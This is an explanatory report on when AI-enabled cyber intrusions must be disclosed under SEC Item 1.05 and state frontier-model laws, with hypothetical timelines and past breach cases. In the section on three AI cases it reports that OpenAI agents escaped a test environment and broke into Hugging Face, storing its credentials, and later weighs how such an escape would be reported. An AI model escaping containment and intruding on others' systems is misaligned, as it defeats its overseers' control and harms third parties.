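# When AI-enabled cyber intrusions must be reported under securities disclosure and state frontier-model rules

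## How an incident report is triggered

An incident reporting rule requires an organisation to tell a regulator, an emergency office, its investors or the people affected when something has gone wrong. Such rules have long covered events such as aircraft accidents and computer break-ins, and a few now cover the most capable AI models. An AI-enabled intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system, with an AI model doing a substantial part of the work. Two kinds of US rule matter most for these intrusions. Federal securities law requires companies with publicly traded shares to tell investors about serious cyber incidents. Laws in California and New York require frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, to report certain safety incidents to the state.

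Under both kinds of rule, an organisation has to report an intrusion only after it learns that the intrusion happened and, usually, that it was serious. Many intrusions look minor at first, so the wording of the trigger, the condition that creates the duty to report, can shift the due date by months or mean that no report is ever due.

### The parts of a reporting rule

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists four things that any reporting system must specify: which events count, what information the report contains, who must or may report, and who receives it. A rule with a deadline must also specify what knowledge starts the clock, how long the organisation has to report, and whether it can complete or correct its report later.

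US securities law requires a listed company to report publicly when an intrusion harms its business. State frontier-model laws instead require the model's developer to report to a state office, even when the damage is to someone else's computers. A privately held company that trains no frontier model can suffer a serious intrusion without having to report it under either set of laws.

Reporting triggers differ mainly in whether they require harm. A harm-based trigger applies only once a specified injury, death or loss has occurred. An event-based trigger applies when a specified kind of event occurs, such as the theft of a certain kind of file, whether or not anyone knows of harm. Securities law instead uses materiality, which means a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the information important. Either a likely or an actual loss can meet that test.

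The knowledge requirement probably matters more than the length of the deadline, though it gets less attention. A US Defense Department rule sets a low bar by covering activity that "may have" occurred, according to a commentary on JD Supra. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, has proposed a higher bar for operators of critical infrastructure, who would have to report within 72 hours of forming a "reasonable belief" that a covered incident has occurred. CISA would allow some preliminary analysis first, but it expects technical specialists, not executives, to do this work, and to take "hours, not days", as quoted in Mondaq's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act*.

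The most demanding trigger is a determination, the organisation's own decision that the incident meets the legal test. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule for material cyber incidents, requires a company to report within four business days of that decision. *Cybersecurity Disclosure* (Gerding, 2023), written by the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, explains that the deadline runs from the decision because in many cases a company cannot judge materiality on the day it discovers an incident. The company must still decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, so it cannot postpone the decision indefinitely.

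Reporting deadlines across US federal cyber rules range from one hour to 60 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*, and some rules use only vague words such as "promptly". Many rules also allow incomplete first reports. A company that lacks some of the required facts when its Item 1.05 filing is due can file without them and amend later, as Gerding describes. CISA's rule would require supplemental reports as new information emerges, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). But a duty to update applies only after a first report, so an intrusion that the organisation judged too minor to report will stay unreported unless someone reassesses it.

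### Five moments and three due dates

Reporting an intrusion involves five distinct events: the intrusion begins, someone finds it (discovery), someone understands its nature and severity, the organisation judges that it meets the legal test (determination) and then files a report. These events can all happen on one day or be spread over years.

A hypothetical US-listed company makes software for hospital infusion pumps. On Monday 2 March, an intruder gets into its network. On Tuesday 14 April, an engineer notices an administrator account nobody remembers creating. The company keeps its logs for only thirty days, so nobody can tell what the account did in early March. On Wednesday 3 June, passwords belonging to the company's hospital customers turn up for sale online, and the company realises that the intruder copied them. Managers and lawyers meet and decide on Tuesday 9 June that the incident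 is material. The company files its report on Monday 15 June.

On 9 September somebody switches off several pumps using a password that one hospital never changed, and a patient is injured. The company does not learn of the injury and its connection with the theft until 21 September.

Three simplified rules, applied to these facts, give three due dates:

| Rule | Clock starts | Report due | Days since the intrusion began |
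|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours from discovery | 14 April | 17 April | 46 |
| Four business days from determination | 9 June | 15 June | 105 |
| Fifteen days from learning that the incident injured someone | 21 September | 6 October | 218 |

On 17 April the company could report little more than an unexplained account. By 15 June it could describe the theft, and hospitals could act on that information. By 6 October a report would come too late to help the patient. If the hospital had changed its password, the harm-based rule would never have required a report, even though the intruder's actions in March would have been the same.

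Under a reasonable-belief standard, the reporting period would start somewhere between 14 April and 3 June, depending on how suspicious a strange administrator account should make a company. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security tried to settle this doubt with a model definition for federal agencies to adopt. It covers an incident that leads to a listed effect, such as a substantial loss of confidentiality, or is still under investigation and "could reasonably lead to" such an effect, as TechTarget quotes it. Under that definition, the company would probably have to report in April.

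Even the dates of an incident can be hard to determine. The European Commission's draft template for AI incidents has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the template does not formally define them. The "end" could be the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. In the invented case, the company may never establish that the intruder arrived on 2 March.

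### Why severity is often unknown at first

The company in the example could have taken fifty days to understand the incident after discovering it even without being careless. One cause of such a delay is incomplete records, since organisations delete old logs, intruders delete recent ones, and some actions leave no log. Sidhu and colleagues also note that the existing memory systems of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, may not keep enough detail for an investigator to trace what the agents did.

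Good records do not remove the delay either. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI to analyse it in hours instead of days, partly to separate real damage from decoy activity. But when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

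Data theft is also hard to notice because the intruder copies the data and leaves the original in place. The owner may see no sign of the loss until the copy appears in a sale or a later attack. The harm may also fall on someone else. The pump company holds the logs but the hospital has the patient, so neither knows how serious the March intrusion was until somebody connects the logs to the patient.

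A company may also not know who or what attacked it. The consequences of a theft depend partly on whether a blackmailer or a foreign intelligence service has the files. When the attacker uses AI, the company may not know which model was involved either. Hugging Face recognised that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but did not know which model powered it, or whether that was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

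### Three AI cases, and who can see what

The people who could recognise an AI-enabled intrusion often each hold only part of the evidence, and who holds which part depends on the kind of case.

When criminals or state hackers use an AI model to find weaknesses, write attack code or work through a network, the victim sees the same odd logins, strange commands and missing data as in ordinary hacking, perhaps at a speed no human team could manage. The victim can seldom tell which model was used. If the attackers use a developer's hosted service, the developer has their accounts, their instructions and the model's answers, but may not know whether the attack succeeded. If they run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer sees nothing. The state mostly depends on what victims and developers tell it, though only the state can compare reports from many victims.

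**An AI agent may intrude without being told to.** There is then no human attacker to catch, and the developer should have the best view of the intrusion, since the agent may be running on the developer's computers. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents were OpenAI models that had got out of a test environment. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own agents, but nothing at the time indicated a link to the breach. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, so for several days the authorities could have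 known of a break-in by an unidentified AI agent while the company running that agent did not know it was responsible.

When an intruder copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it, the developer is also the victim. It may notice the copying, but it cannot see how the copy is used, because the copy runs on somebody else's hardware. Anyone later attacked with the stolen model sees an intrusion by an unknown AI system. A state authority might be the only body able to connect the theft to the later attack, and only if it learns of both.

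### Waiting for harm

This division of knowledge is the main argument against harm-based triggers. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, observe that a developer may see a theft of weights, or see its model helping someone to build a weapon, but not see the harm that follows outside its systems. Under a harm-based rule, the developer would then have to report on something it cannot observe. They propose requiring a report before harm occurs when three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. As a precedent, they cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

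Most current AI rules require a report only after harm has occurred. California counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no AI instrument with a binding duty to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. South Korea's guidance for the financial sector comes closest, since a concern that an incident may occur is enough to trigger a report to the supervisor.

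The argument for waiting is that broad triggers would produce too many reports. Gerding defends the materiality test on the ground that some companies face cyber attacks at least daily. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly inclusive criteria in other fields have buried important reports among unimportant ones, and recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms. This is a good argument against broad triggers but a weaker one against event-based triggers, because a list of events can be short. Mandatory reporting of smallpox generates few reports, and the same would presumably be true of the theft of a frontier model's weights. An event-based trigger still depends on someone noticing the event, and Bommasani and colleagues make the related point that those who must report need to be equipped to monitor for it.

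### Public and confidential reports

A report to investors and a report to an agency can describe the same intrusion but serve different purposes. Public disclosure is meant to inform people who trade the company's shares. When the SEC adopted its rule in 2023, it pointed to evidence that late disclosure leaves shares mispriced and that attackers, employees and others can profit by trading before the news comes out. Investors do not need the technical details of the intrusion for this purpose, and the final rule focuses on the incident's material effects on the company.

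Confidential reports help an authority to act. CISA uses them to link attacks that look unrelated, identify campaigns and warn likely targets, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). These uses depend on technical detail, and an early report can still be useful even if it has gaps. Reporting a half-understood incident in private is also less risky for a company, because a mistaken first impression does not move its share price. Bommasani and colleagues favour letting agencies keep AI incident reports confidential to protect proprietary information, but suggest that agencies might share anonymised findings with other developers.

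The two purposes can conflict. Some commenters on the SEC's proposal wanted companies to file a nonpublic report first and make it public when a police investigation ended. Senator Rob Portman objected that the rule would make public information that was meant to stay confidential under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, the statute behind CISA's proposed rule. The SEC kept disclosure public, but required less detail than it had proposed and allowed a delay where the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

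The securities rule does not stop a company from telling the authorities sooner. Gerding encouraged companies to contact the FBI and CISA as early as possible, well before deciding whether an incident is material. Item 1.05 does not require this. A CISA rule would require early confidential reports from much of US industry, but it was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, MeriTalk reported.

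## The securities disclosure rule and what companies file under it

While CISA's rule is pending, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K is the main federal rule in force that requires listed companies in almost every industry to report intrusions. The filings are public, so anyone can see how companies use the rule, but only in cases where they decided to file.

### What counts as an incident

The duty covers any "cybersecurity incident" that a company finds material. The SEC defined such an incident as an unauthorised event on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information on them. Some commenters on the draft worried that the word "jeopardises" would cover too much. The SEC kept it because a theft can matter to investors before it has cost the company anything. It gave the example of a company that has intellectual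 property stolen and can foresee the damage as the thief sells it to others. The theft of an AI model's weights fits that example well.

The SEC also generally counts accidents as unauthorised, so a company that exposes its customers' data by mistake has had an incident even if no attacker was involved. The definition extends to systems a company uses but does not own, so a company that keeps its data with a cloud provider must consider a breach at the provider. But the SEC does not generally expect the company to make enquiries beyond its regular contacts with the provider, so the company may not learn how serious a breach was until the provider chooses to describe it.

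Some intrusions consist of many small events. The SEC first proposed that companies disclose, in their quarterly or annual reports, any set of minor incidents that had become material together. Many companies objected that they had too many such events to report to senior managers, and that keeping and analysing the data would cost too much. The SEC dropped the proposal and relied instead on the words "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" in the definition of an incident. If one attacker breaks in repeatedly, or several attackers exploit the same weakness, the company has to judge the combined effect. But a company that treats each event as routine and keeps little data on it may not notice for a long time that the events are related.

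### When an incident is material

The materiality test comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact is material when a reasonable shareholder would very probably regard it as important in deciding how to vote. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five people on its board, and the two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of everything TSC owned to National. A shareholder sued because the companies had left out facts about how far National already controlled TSC. The appeals court had required only that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider a fact important, which the Supreme Court thought was too low a bar.

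The Court wrote that doubts about whether a fact is important will be common, and that courts should resolve them in favour of investors. It also warned that if the standard for importance is too low, managers who fear being sued may bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". People arguing about the cyber rule still quote both passages.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) is a better guide than *TSC* for a company that has just found an intruder, because the company must assess possibilities rather than settled facts. Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it had been holding talks with the eventual buyer. It argued that merger talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that test and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing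 its probability against its likely magnitude, "in light of the totality of the company activity".

Roughly, one multiplies the probability of an event by its magnitude and compares the result with the size of the company. A 5% chance of losing $2 billion weighs about as much as a certain loss of $100 million, which is a small amount for a company that earns $50 billion a year but most of a year's profit for one that earns $150 million. The Court also endorsed an earlier judge's remark that a merger can be material sooner for a small company, because being bought ends its existence. By the same reasoning, a breach that could ruin a company may be material even while ruin is unlikely.

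The Court did not require anyone to multiply probability by magnitude, and the SEC declined to set a dollar threshold for cyber incidents. The SEC noted that damage to a company's reputation may be material even if it is hard to measure, and that a theft of information may be material because of the harm to customers. It also refused to define materiality differently for cybersecurity, citing the warning in *Basic* that a test based on any single fact will cover too much or too little.

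In principle, a company can apply the *Basic* test even when it learns facts late, because it can redo the balancing whenever the evidence changes. In practice, the probability is much harder to estimate for an intrusion than for a merger, because the company has to work out what the intruder did. For a merger, the Court suggested looking at board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers, which are records of the company's own actions.

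### From discovery to filing

After discovering an incident, the company must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material. The SEC had proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable" but softened the wording after companies complained that they would have to decide with too little information. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include postponing a board committee's meeting on the incident beyond the time the committee normally takes to convene, and extending internal deadlines for assessing severity in order to put off disclosure. A company also cannot wait for a complete investigation if it already knows enough to decide, for instance that someone has copied a large amount of especially important data.

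All these examples concern a company that suspects something serious and stalls. A company that instead investigates honestly, underestimates what happened and moves on has probably done nothing wrong, because the SEC accepts normal internal practices and disclosure controls as evidence of good faith.

The filing is due four business days after the company decides the incident is material. It must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the business. The SEC had also wanted companies to state whether the incident was continuing, whether they had repaired the damage and whether the intruder had compromised any data, but it dropped these requirements. It thought four business days would be enough because a company that has just judged an incident material should already have most of the required facts.

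A company that files without some of the required information must say so in the filing. It must then determine the missing information without unreasonable delay and amend the filing within four business days of obtaining it. This duty covers only the missing information, not everything the company learns later. The company may separately have to correct a statement that was wrong when made. Courts have disagreed about whether it must also update a statement that was right at first and became misleading later.

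The instruction on amendments does not require a company to state when it learned the new facts, and amendments often omit that date. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether the company met the four-day deadline.

A company that files Item 1.05 late does not lose its right to use Form S-3, a short form for selling new securities, and the failure to file does not by itself count as fraud under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. The SEC granted this protection because managers have to judge materiality quickly, but it refused a request to reduce companies' liability for misleading statements in the filing. The SEC can still enforce the deadline, but companies probably worry more about filing something wrong than about filing late.

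The Attorney General can postpone a filing on grounds of national security or public safety for up to 30 days from the original due date, and can then add another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a further 60 days, but only for national security. Any delay beyond those 120 days would require an exemption from the SEC. F5, a maker of networking equipment, delayed a disclosure under this provision in 2025. The provision postpones only filings that are already due, so it doesn't help a company that is late because it does not yet understand the incident.

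### An incident that becomes material on day 90

A hypothetical payroll-software company earns $100 million a year. On Tuesday 3 February 2026 (day 0), it finds an intruder on a test server. By Friday 13 February (day 10), its investigators have found no sign that the intruder went any further. They estimate a 2% chance that he copied customers' tax records, a theft that would cost the company $60 million. Cleaning up the server will cost about $500,000 in any case, so the expected cost is about $1.7 million. The managers also consider the company's reputation and customer relations, decide that the incident is immaterial and file nothing.

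On Monday 4 May, day 90, a customer finds its employees' tax records for sale. The company matches them to a file that an engineer had copied to the test server the year before. The theft is now almost certain and would cost more than half a year's profit, so the managers decide the same day that the incident is material. The filing is due on Friday 8 May, day 94. The company can say in the filing that it does not yet know how many people the theft affects. If it gets the number on Tuesday 12 May, it has to amend the filing by Monday 18 May.

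If the February estimate was reasonable, the company has followed the rule throughout. Investors have still traded its shares for three months without knowing of the theft. A shorter limit would hardly have helped them, because the four-day limit accounts for only four of the 94 days.

The company could have disclosed the intrusion voluntarily in February under Item 8.01, the Form 8-K item for other events, and the customer would have known about it from then on. The company would still have had to file under Item 1.05 within four business days of its decision in May, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains, and perhaps to add details missing from the first filing.

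The May filing also depends on someone connecting the stolen records to the old intrusion. Item 1.05 does not require a company to keep its logs or re-examine an incident after judging it immaterial. If the company had deleted the server's contents in March, it might never have matched the records, and it would have continued to treat the incident as immaterial.

### Undecided cases move to Item 8.01

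The rule took effect for most companies on 18 December 2023. Over the next five months, many companies filed under Item 1.05 while stating that they had not yet decided whether the incident was material, according to *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024), by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Microsoft, for example, had not determined the likely financial impact when it filed in January 2024. These companies reported earlier than the rule required.

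On 21 May 2024, Gerding (2024) asked companies in *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found material, because investors might otherwise assume that every incident reported there was material. He encouraged companies to use a different item, such as Item 8.01, for any incident they chose to disclose that was immaterial or that they had not yet assessed for materiality. He added that he valued voluntary disclosures and did not mean to discourage them. The statement has no legal force because it expresses the SEC staff's view and the commissioners never approved it.

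If a company is sure that an incident is material but cannot yet tell what the impact will be, it must still file under Item 1.05 and state that it has not yet determined the impact. This can happen, for instance, when an intruder has taken an enormous amount of sensitive data.

Companies seem to have followed the advice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig counted 41 companies, out of several thousand listed, that had disclosed cyber incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024. Of these, 26 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05. The count does not show how many of the 26 had decided their incident was immaterial and how many were still deciding.

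The statement made Item 1.05 easier to read, because a filing there should now mean that the company considers the incident material. But it made incidents whose severity is still unclear harder to follow. Item 8.01 is still the better place for an early warning, but filing there is optional, as Jenner & Block's *The SEC's Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* explains, and the item does not prescribe what a company must write about a cyber incident. If a company files there and then files nothing further, readers cannot tell whether it found the incident immaterial or never finished assessing it.

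### Whether the rule notices AI

Under Item 1.05, a company would have to disclose an attacker's use of AI only if the company knew about it and it was a material aspect of the incident. The company can leave out technical details that would impede its response. Item 1.05 has no specific requirement to disclose how an attacker got in or whether they used AI, although when the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it mentioned that people with no programming skills could use AI to write attack code as one reason threats might grow.

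The rule applies whatever method the attacker used, so a costly AI-enabled intrusion is as reportable as any other costly intrusion, and the SEC does not need to rewrite the form whenever methods change. But it also means that nobody can use the filings to count AI-enabled intrusions. If an AI agent broke into twenty listed companies, all twenty filings could describe "unauthorised access" without mentioning AI.

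One filing from 2026 does mention AI, though it involves no intruder. On Tuesday 5 May a Pennsylvania bank learned that somebody had put customers' information, including names, dates of birth and social security numbers, into an AI application the bank had not authorised. The person was presumably an employee. CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that the bank's parent judged the incident material two days later and filed on Monday 11 May, two business days before the deadline. *Cybersecurity 8-K Filed for 'Shadow AI'* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, calls it the first Item 1.05 filing about "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of AI at work.

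CB Financial Services expected no material effect on its finances, and the bank's operations and payment systems kept running. It decided to file because of the volume and sensitivity of the information, the kind of judgement the SEC had in mind when it declined to set a dollar threshold. The speed is impressive, but the case was easy to assess because the bank did not have to work out what an unknown intruder had done. It could establish within two days that the information was sensitive, though it was still investigating the scope and cause when it filed.

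CB Financial's filing mentions AI because the data went to an AI application. In an AI-enabled intrusion, the attacker uses the AI, and the victim may never see it. CB Financial's case therefore shows that the rule can reach accidents with AI tools, but it is very weak evidence that filings would reveal an attack carried out by AI.

### Which AI developers have to file

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are listed companies and have been subject to Item 1.05 from the start. Anthropic became subject to it when it went public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). If Anthropic discovered an incident before then but judged it material afterwards, it would probably have to file, since the duty depends on the date of that judgment. xAI belongs to SpaceX, so an incident there comes under the rule only if SpaceX has to file public-company reports. OpenAI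 and Hugging Face are privately held and do not have to file, so the July 2026 intrusion could not trigger Item 1.05 for either of them, although a listed customer might have had to consider its own losses.

Foreign developers with shares on a US exchange often report on a different form, 6-K. The SEC added material cyber incidents to that form too. However, a company has to submit information about an incident only if it publishes that information, is required to publish it, or gives it to shareholders under the rules of its home country or stock exchange.

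Even the listed developers may not have to report a serious intrusion under the rule. Alphabet is so large that an intrusion would matter to a reasonable investor only if it did enormous damage or badly hurt the company's reputation. An intrusion too small to be material at Alphabet might well be material at Anthropic, which depends much more on a single family of models. A thief who copied the weights of Anthropic's best model would have taken a large part of what investors had paid for, and the company would probably have to report the theft even if no one had used the copy yet.

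The definition of an incident creates a larger gap, because an incident under Item 1.05 has to jeopardise the filing company's own systems or information. If criminals used a listed developer's hosted model to break into a hospital, the attack would pass through the developer's systems but endanger the hospital's systems and data. The developer would therefore probably have no incident to assess, even if the criminals attacked many hospitals. The hospital would have to file only if it belonged to a listed company and the loss was material to that company.

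It is less clear whether Item 1.05 would apply if a listed developer's own AI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into another company. The escape could count as an unauthorised event that jeopardised the developer's systems. The developer would then have to consider the consequences for its business, and the SEC mentions lawsuits and government investigations among those that can be material. If the escape did not jeopardise anything of the developer's own, Item 1.05 would not apply, even if the other company was badly harmed.

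### The campaign to withdraw the rule

Banks and other businesses have been trying to remove Item 1.05. A 2025 petition on the SEC's *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* page asks the commission to rescind it and the matching requirement for foreign companies. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) include letters from the National Association of Manufacturers, a bank and a group of consumer and privacy organisations led by Consumer Reports.

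On 10 April 2026, five financial trade associations, including the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and Item 106, which requires companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risks. If the SEC keeps both items, the associations want it to narrow them and protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity, as Gharia (2026) summarises in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks for the same relief for foreign companies. The SEC does not appear to have proposed any change to Item 1.05 in response.

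Many of the objections to the rule go back to 2023. Companies told the SEC that a public filing could alert an intruder who was still inside their systems, and that early filings would be tentative and could move share prices without good reason. The SEC answered the first objection by cutting the technical detail that companies must give, and accepted that some risk of tipping off intruders would remain. On the second, it granted that an incident may occasionally look material and turn out not to be, but argued that delaying disclosure would lead to far more mispricing.

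Some companies had suggested reporting incidents in quarterly and annual reports instead. The SEC replied that if two companies had similar incidents, and one judged its incident material early in the quarter and the other at the end, both would report at about the same time. The first company's investors would therefore wait weeks or months longer.

If the rule were withdrawn, the general anti-fraud rules would still prohibit listed companies from misleading investors. Disclosure would probably return to something like the position before 2023, when the SEC had only guidance on how older disclosure rules applied to cyber incidents. Companies then reported material incidents mostly in their annual reports, in widely varying detail. For an incident discovered late, waiting for the annual report would delay disclosure by as much as a year, on top of the time the company needed to understand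 the incident.

The SEC's current chair sympathises with the general complaint about disclosure. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, Atkins (2026) said that years of rulemaking had produced paperwork that can obscure more than it explains, and he quoted the "avalanche" passage from *TSC*. In 2023 the SEC had quoted the other passage, about resolving doubts in favour of investors. Atkins was talking about long annual reports and proxy statements, so his argument applies better to Item 106 than to Item 1.05, which requires a company to report only what it has itself found material. Fifteen filings are also too few to overwhelm investors. The stronger case against Item 1.05 is that publicity can hurt a company in the middle of an attack, and the answer to that depends partly on whether the authorities get a confidential report anyway.

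### Incidents that leave no filing

The filings do not show how often companies wrongly judge an incident immaterial. A company that reaches that judgment normally files nothing, so outsiders see neither the incident nor the reasoning. The 15 companies that used Item 1.05 in Greenberg Traurig's count might have assessed 30 incidents or 3,000.

Annual reports do not fill this gap. Item 106 requires companies to disclose whether cyber threats, including earlier incidents, have materially affected them or are reasonably likely to do so, and a company that has dismissed an incident will usually answer on that basis. When the SEC adopted the rule, it noted evidence that companies may be underreporting cyber incidents. That evidence came from a survey, since a missing filing does not show whether the company had no incident, correctly judged one immaterial or overlooked the most serious part of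 one.

The filings are also a poor guide to how long companies take to understand an intrusion. Readers can work out the delay when a company gives all the dates, as CB Financial did, but only for incidents that the company eventually recognised as material. Victims usually notice ransomware quickly, because the attacker wants money and their computers stop working. A quiet theft is easier to dismiss, and the company may never revisit it, so the typical delay is probably longer than it appears from the filings. The payroll company's intrusion entered the record on day 94 only because a customer recognised its own employees' tax records.

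## Breaches whose severity became clear months or years later

SEC orders, court papers, company filings and official inquiries describe several large breaches in enough detail to show why disclosure was delayed. In some cases, the company did not know what had happened. In others, its security staff knew but did not tell the people who decide on disclosure, or those people knew and played the breach down. A different reporting trigger could have shortened Yahoo's delay considerably but Marriott's very little, although Marriott's breach took more than twice as long to become public.

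The table shows the time from the start of each intrusion to its disclosure at six companies. Where only the month is known, the number of days is a range. Companies had no duty to make a formal determination before December 2023, so the column for determinations is mostly empty.

| Company | Intrusion began | Discovery | Severity understood | Determination | Public disclosure | Days undetected | Days from discovery to disclosure |
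|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | December 2014 | December 2014 | December 2014 | No date known | 22 September 2016 | A few | 631 to 661 |
| Marriott (Starwood) | 29 July 2014 | 8 September 2018 | 19 November 2018 | No date known | 30 November 2018 | 1,502 | 83 |
| SolarWinds | January 2019 | 12 December 2020 | 12 December 2020 | No date known | 14 December 2020 | 681 to 711 | 2 |
| Unisys | 2020 | December 2020 | No date known | No date known | Only as a hypothetical risk, in annual reports for 2020 and 2021 | Unknown | Not applicable |
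| Microsoft | Late November 2023 | 12 January 2024 | In stages, until at least 8 March 2024 | None by 8 March 2024 | 19 January 2024 | About 50 | 7 |
| F5 | At least a year before discovery, according to press reports | 9 August 2025 | No date known | Probably early September 2025 | 15 October 2025 | At least 365 | 67 |

These breaches are atypical. A regulator, a court or the company itself published their dates, usually after the breach had turned out to be enormous. The table cannot include intrusions that a company still considers minor or has never found. The cases show how delays arise, but they are of little use for estimating the average delay.

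### Yahoo knew within days

According to the SEC's 2018 press release *Altaba, Formerly Known as Yahoo!, Charged*, Yahoo's security team learned within days of the December 2014 intrusion that Russian hackers had stolen usernames, email addresses, phone numbers, birth dates and other details of hundreds of millions of users, data the team called the company's "crown jewels". The team told members of senior management and the legal department. For almost two years after that, Yahoo's quarterly and annual reports mentioned data breaches only as something that might happen.

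In July 2016 Yahoo agreed to sell its main business to Verizon for about $4.8 billion, and in the published contract it denied knowing of any significant breach. That September it disclosed a theft of user data. Verizon later took $350 million off the price because of this theft and an older one. The price cut is unusually direct evidence that the breaches were material, because a well-advised buyer put a figure on them. In April 2018 Altaba, which was what remained of Yahoo after the sale, agreed to pay a $35 million penalty.

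Yahoo's managers knew about the breach in 2014 but did not disclose it, and a different reporting trigger could probably have helped. No rule then set a deadline for telling investors about a breach. Item 1.05 would have required the managers to assess materiality promptly, but they could still have convinced themselves that the theft was immaterial. A 72-hour rule counted from discovery would have required a report in December 2014, whatever they thought of the breach's importance to investors. The company could have broken that rule too, but its lawyers would have known they were missing a fixed deadline, and a regulator could have proved the violation from the date on an email.

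In the older theft, hackers copied Yahoo's user data in August 2013. The company found out only in November 2016, when law enforcement officers brought it files that someone claimed were Yahoo's. In December 2016 Yahoo announced that the theft affected more than one billion accounts. On 3 October 2017, 293 days later, it corrected the number to three billion, which was every account it had. No trigger could have produced a report in the first three years, when Yahoo didn't know about the theft, and only a duty to update could have affected the later correction.

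### Four companies that described a breach too mildly

In 2020, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management software for large organisations. Thousands of customers installed the updates. In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies over how they had described intrusions by the same hackers. Unisys, Avaya and Check Point had learned of the hackers' access in 2020 and Mimecast in 2021, according to Security Affairs' *SEC fined 4 companies for misleading disclosures*. Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000. The SEC accused the companies of negligence, not deliberate deception, and they neither admitted nor denied its findings.

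Avaya told investors that the hackers had accessed a "limited number" of its email messages, although it knew that they had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Mimecast sells email security, so its product code and customers' passwords are among the most damaging things it could lose. FX News Group's *SEC fines four cos nearly $7M for misleading disclosures regarding cyber risks* reports that Mimecast disclosed the intrusion quickly and announced more as it investigated, but that the SEC found it had left out what kind of code the hackers took and how many encrypted credentials they accessed.

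Check Point's case is the most debatable. The SEC objected that the company had described its cyber risks in generic terms, even though the description acknowledged that intrusions did occur. Willkie's *The SEC Settles Enforcement Actions With Four Companies for Cyber Disclosure Failures* (2024) points out that this objection went further than those in earlier cases, in which companies had presented breaches as hypothetical after suffering one.

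A different reporting trigger would not have helped investors in Avaya or Mimecast, because both companies disclosed their intrusions within a few months. The SEC faulted the content of those disclosures. A form that required companies to state the type and quantity of stolen data might have helped. The SEC dropped a roughly similar requirement from Item 1.05 in 2023.

### Knowledge that stayed with the security staff

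Unisys did worse than the other three companies. It described cyber attacks as a hypothetical risk after suffering two intrusions linked to the SolarWinds hackers, who had taken gigabytes of data. According to Willkie, the SEC found that weak internal controls had contributed to the misleading statements in Unisys's annual reports for 2020 and 2021. Listed companies must have procedures for getting important information to the people who prepare their public reports, but Unisys's procedures did not adequately require security staff to pass on what they had found.

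In July 2020 Blackbaud, which sells software to charities, announced that a ransomware attacker had not obtained donors' bank details or social security numbers. Within days, its technology and customer service staff learned that the attacker had. They did not tell the managers responsible for disclosure, and in August the company filed a quarterly report without the information. Blackbaud corrected its account on 29 September, 75 days after the first announcement, and paid the SEC $3 million in 2023.

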